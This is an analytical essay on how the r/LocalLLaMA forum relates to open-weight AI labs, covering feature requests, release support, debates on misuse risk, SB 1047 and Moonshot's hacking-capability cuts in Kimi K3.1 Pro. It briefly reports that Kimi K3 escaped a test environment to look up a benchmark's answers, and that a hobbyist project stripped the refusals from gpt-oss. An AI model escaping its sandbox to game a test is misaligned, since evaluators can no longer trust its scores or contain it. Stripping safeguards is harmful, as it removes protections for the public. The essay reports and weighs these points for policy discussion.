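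Users had an early chance to shape Google's Gemma. Lee and colleagues describe a thread collecting wishes for a future version, in which members asked for better support for other languages, user-defined personas, and looser content filters. Their data end in January 2025, before Gemma 3 came out that March, so they don't trace what became of the requests. Even if the model closely matched the list, some matches would be better evidence of influence than others. User-defined personas are a more distinctive request than support for more languages, which any company with customers around the world wants.

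In August 2026 two other labs came closer to what Moonshot's audience had asked for. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, just above the range Moonshot had floated, and uses Moonshot's linear attention in 34 of its 45 layers, according to an analysis relayed by AINews. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that it was far too big for the name "Flash", since an earlier GLM Flash had only 30 billion. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, plus a large lookup table of short phrases that can sit in a computer's ordinary memory rather than on the graphics card. One forum user estimated that the model and table together would need about 82 GB at 4 bits. That size suits people with expensive home machines, but only the timing suggests that either lab was responding to them.

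### Day-one support

A new model has day-one support if it works in common inference engines on the day of its release. The engine needs code for the model's arrangement of layers and the right chat template, which turns a conversation into a single text for the model, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If these markers differ from those used in training, the model may fail to follow instructions or to stop generating text, and a user could easily conclude that the model is bad even if its weights are good.

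GLM-5.3-Flash had this problem. Shortly after the launch, Li announced that Z.ai had updated the chat template and that early users should download the model again, which meant about 331 GB for the smaller official version. Earlier reviews may have reflected the old template rather than the model's abilities. Shumer had also blamed faulty files for Reflection's poor scores, but Z.ai's correction was public, so anyone could repeat their tests and see whether the results improved.

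Li had described the likely cause ten months earlier. Z.ai typically released a model within hours of finishing its training, after a quick evaluation. He wanted to give inference companies and makers of coding tools about a week to try each model, but often could give them only two or three hours' notice, when some of them were asleep. AINews doesn't say who found the fault in the GLM template, so it's unclear whether r/LocalLLaMA played a part in the correction.

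Lee and colleagues recommend day-one support because members spend a lot of time repairing releases when they could be building new tools. They also want labs to publish benchmarks for quantised versions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next partly met the first recommendation, with vLLM support and ready-made GGUF files at launch, but members were still following an unfinished change to llama.cpp on release day.

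### Promotion

Labs also use the forum to advertise. Li said that Z.ai's overseas growth came mainly from X and Reddit, and that its customers in a given country depended partly on who used those sites. One of the busier r/LocalLLaMA threads in AINews' August issue was about a promotional image for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. AMAs are also advertising, since they give a company hours of attention from people who may recommend its model at work. Members get useful answers, and everyone can see who is speaking for the company.

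Covert promotion would be a more serious problem for anyone who relies on the forum's opinions. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai offered it anonymously as "Ox Alpha", and people spent weeks guessing who had made it. Li had said in October 2025 that the company didn't try to make models famous before launch, so its approach had evidently changed. One X user alleged that Z.ai had also used accounts to create hype about the model. AINews calls the claim unverified, and it concerns posts on X, so it is not evidence that anyone manipulated votes on r/LocalLLaMA.

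## What the forum says about risk, and who has listened

Members of r/LocalLLaMA argue about AI regulation far more than about the harms it is meant to prevent. In the discussions Lee and colleagues labelled by hand, 85 labels concern regulation and 28 concern risk. Many of the arguments follow from why members want open-weight models.

### What members value

Purists on the forum disagree about what counts as open source. Some demand training data and code. Others reason from ordinary software licences, which let a program's author keep its icons closed as long as users can supply their own. They treat weights like icons, so they consider a system open source if its inference code is open, even if its weights are not. Pragmatists pointed out that few users will earn enough from a model to reach the commercial limits in its licence, and one asked Meta's critics to be "a bit more grateful".

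This dispute matters little for safety, because a downloaded model is easy to copy and alter whether or not its maker publishes the training data.

Members' reasons for wanting such models matter more. One used a language model in therapy and had to keep patients' conversations on a local machine. Another complained that an online model gave wildly different answers to the same prompt. Members also objected to "paternalistic" safety filters, which one compared to "a dull knife that can't cut". They use fine-tunes without these filters for purposes such as horror stories and erotic role-play, but filters can also interfere with more serious uses. AI Signal (2026), a digest of AI discussions, described a test in which a small Gemma 4 model, used as an offline guide for emergencies, refused to explain first aid.

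Lee and colleagues report that members in their sample saw little risk of misuse. Their label counts look more balanced, with 14 for high risk and 14 for low. But their example of high risk is a comment about companies that sell "long-term relationships" with chatbots, while their low-risk example is about scams. Someone could worry about lonely chatbot users without believing that open weights help criminals.

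Because the sample favours heavily commented threads, these counts can't show what share of members hold either view. If one member in ten thought safety rules were a pretext for monopoly, and such members were nine times as likely as others to comment on regulation, they would write half the comments. Nobody knows the real difference in commenting rates, so the share of members can't be calculated from the share of comments.

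### The bad-actor argument

The forum's main argument against restricting open-weight models has four steps:

1. People who want to do harm exist whatever the labs release.
2. They can do harm without open-weight models. "Does the absence of an LLM prevent people from scamming others?" one member asked.
3. Restricting these models therefore won't stop them.
4. It would also drive other users from trusted sites to a black market, where files are less safe.

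The first step is true, since LLaMA spread by torrent when Meta tried to limit access. The fourth has some support in the threads that Lee and colleagues sampled, which include warnings about malicious GGUF files.

The third step doesn't show whether restrictions are worthwhile. Scammers worked without language models before, but one person using a model that writes a thousand tailored messages an hour could do the work of a gang. Restrictions could reduce the harm without stopping every scammer, much as locks reduce burglary.

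Critics of open release add that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that anyone with the weights can remove its safety training. Many members count both as advantages. In March 2026 a forum thread announced that a hobbyist project had "defeated" the refusals in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The thread got a score of 685, according to AI Signal. Some members saw the irreversibility described by Lee and colleagues as a motive for release, arguing that companies release weights to make later laws harder to pass, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are everywhere. If they are right, enforcement would also be pointless after a release that turned out to be a mistake.

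### How much a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues ask a more useful question, which is how much harm releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. They call this marginal risk. The bad-actor argument assumes that marginal risk is close to zero. That may be true for one model and one kind of crime but not for another, so the assumption needs testing each time.

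Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that these versions did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for "High" capability. On biological tests, they scored about the same as the best existing open-weight models or slightly higher. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the results contributed to the decision to release. They support the forum's position for gpt-oss, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

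Small marginal risks can add up over many releases. If ten models in a row are each 5% more useful to an attacker than the one before, the tenth is 63% more useful than the model that preceded the first. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains how the lab assessed its Inkling models, says it is important but not sufficient for a model not to advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities.

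By 2026 the argument had shifted towards hacking, where the evidence is less favourable to the forum's position. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that open-weight models had become extremely useful for several kinds of attack. It cited an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 performed "competitively" with leading closed models on structured security tasks. That partly supports the bad-actor argument, because restricting closed models achieves less when attackers have a free alternative, although they have that alternative because labs released it.

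Structured tasks are also easier than a whole attack. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models on narrow skills at four levels of difficulty, and separately on simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In July 2026, before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the British test, K3 was far behind the leading closed models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Such a model could still help an amateur, so this result puts a limit on the marginal risk but doesn't show that it is small.

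Some people who accept that open weights could lead to many deaths still see a case for releasing them. The essay *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* guesses that releasing models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation. It also argues that open weights help safety researchers and make the public more aware of AI, which could reduce the larger danger of AI systems taking control. This is a much better argument for openness than the one about bad actors, because it estimates the deaths and weighs them against the possible benefits.

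### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most expensive AI models, is the clearest place to look for the forum's political influence. Members objected that its "kill switch" was incompatible with open-source distribution, since a developer can't switch off a file on somebody else's computer. Some saw "safety" as a cover for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competition.

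The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers had to write a safety plan, test for "critical harm" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown covered training and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's computers.

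Members may have been objecting to an earlier draft. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarised a version whose shutdown clause applied to "a covered model" without saying who had to control the model. The committee nevertheless assured the "open source community" that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". Lee and colleagues don't date the comments, so it is unclear which version members meant.

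The bill's release rules gave open-weight developers a better reason to worry. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its safety plan had to cover what others might do to the model after release, including removing its safeguards. Open-weight developers would have found this standard harder to meet because, unlike companies with closed models, they can't watch for misuse and cut off a customer once the weights are published.

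On the other hand, the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a limited test of marginal risk. It also left hobbyists alone, since a fine-tune made its creator a regulated developer only if it cost more than $10 million. According to the committee, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computation needed to fall under the bill. Members stood to lose future releases of very large models from companies like Meta.

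Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) doesn't mention open source, open weights or any forum. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. If so, that would be a reason to regulate the kind of model r/LocalLLaMA members run at home. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

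No known record links the forum to the veto. The committee's reassurance shows that legislators had heard the kill-switch complaint by 18 June, but many others could have brought it to them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), as did the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Because so many organisations objected at the same time, the timing doesn't show whether Reddit contributed.

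The forum's influence on policy advice is easier to trace. Lee and colleagues, drawing partly on members' conversations, recommend that regulators consider how people use a model as well as the scale of its training. This recommendation resembles Newsom's criticism but came almost two years after his veto.

### When home computers might catch up

A forum can also affect debate by changing how soon people expect a danger to arrive. In July 2026, a chart reportedly spread from r/LocalLLaMA to X. It estimated that leading AI capabilities take about 25 months on average to reach consumer hardware. It projected that by about July 2028 people could run a model on such hardware comparable to Claude Mythos, the closed Anthropic model behind much of the alarm about hacking.

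No established source gives the chart's data points or the criteria for calling two models comparable, so the 25-month figure can't be checked. In any case, the chart's spread would only show that people saw it and wouldn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

Estimates of the delay depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. A 25-month delay ending in July 2028 starts in June 2026. From the same starting point, Epoch's delay would end between December 2026 and June 2027, at least a year sooner. Epoch compared models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning and on user preferences, and warned that the real delay may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

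Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) measured progress rather than delay. The best model a MacBook Pro could run rose from a score of 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis' index in 24 months, which the article describes as doubling every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is right, but a model that scores 20 on such an index isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 10, so it would be a mistake to extend the curve to predict when these models will be capable of dangerous hacking.

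An average delay across many tasks may be a poor guide to how long the delay is for hacking. In July 2026 even K3, at about 1.4 terabytes, was well behind closed models at hacking. A home version that matched Mythos would have to use about a fortieth of that memory to fit on Epoch's gaming card.

An attacker doesn't need to wait for a home version, however, since anyone with enough money can rent servers to run a large open-weight model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* divides the problem into three parts: the weights, the software that gives the model tools, and the computing power to run it. The article opposes the alarm about open weights but admits that hacking is a more tangible danger than the ones people feared from GPT-4. The date when consumer hardware can run such a model may be useful to hobbyists, but well-funded criminals could run it on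 rented servers much sooner.

### Anthropic's degraded models

In April 2026, members found fresh support for one of their oldest arguments, that local models matter. Anthropic had published an account of problems with its hosted models, and a member cited it as proof in a thread titled "Anthropic admits to have made hosted models more stupid", which reached a score of 1,264.

AI Signal's summary of the discussion is milder than the thread's title. It describes changing how much a model reasoned and clearing earlier context, both without users' consent. These are changes to the service around a model and don't require new weights. They could make answers worse by mistake or as a deliberate trade-off, and the title doesn't distinguish between the two.

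In both cases, the members are right that a company can change a hosted model overnight, while a file on a user's own disk stays the same until the user replaces it. Members were already making this complaint in the threads that Lee and colleagues studied, so the incident probably reinforced their opinion rather than creating it. There is no sign that the thread affected Anthropic, which had published its account first.

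Members were also quick to suspect commercial motives behind Anthropic's warnings. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. In one popular thread, a member argued that Anthropic's real aim was to counter the good reputation of Chinese open-weight models. Members had voiced much the same suspicion about SB 1047. They may be right about Anthropic's motive, but its accusation could still be true.

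### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro shows a lab that did listen to r/LocalLLaMA making a decision about safety. The company said it had left hacking material out of the training data so that the open release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin gives results from Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
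|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot seems to have applied the idea of marginal risk here. The cuts put K3.1 Pro slightly behind DeepSeek's open-weight model, which it would otherwise have beaten. But they lowered its score by only 9.5 percentage points, and the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than K3. By comparing K3.1 Pro with a recent rival, Moonshot could release a model far better at hacking than its last one and still say that it was not extending the frontier.

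Leaving material out of training also differs from teaching a model to refuse. Removing a model's refusals can't give it knowledge it never learned, though further training might.

No published account of the forum's reaction has surfaced. There is also no evidence that users asked for the cuts, which go against the preference for unrestricted models that Lee and colleagues found. Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, and the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the announcement with growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

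Users had asked Moonshot for smaller models, but the company appears to have acted on safety without any request from them. Users who dislike the result can still switch to DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download and which did better on the same hacking test.
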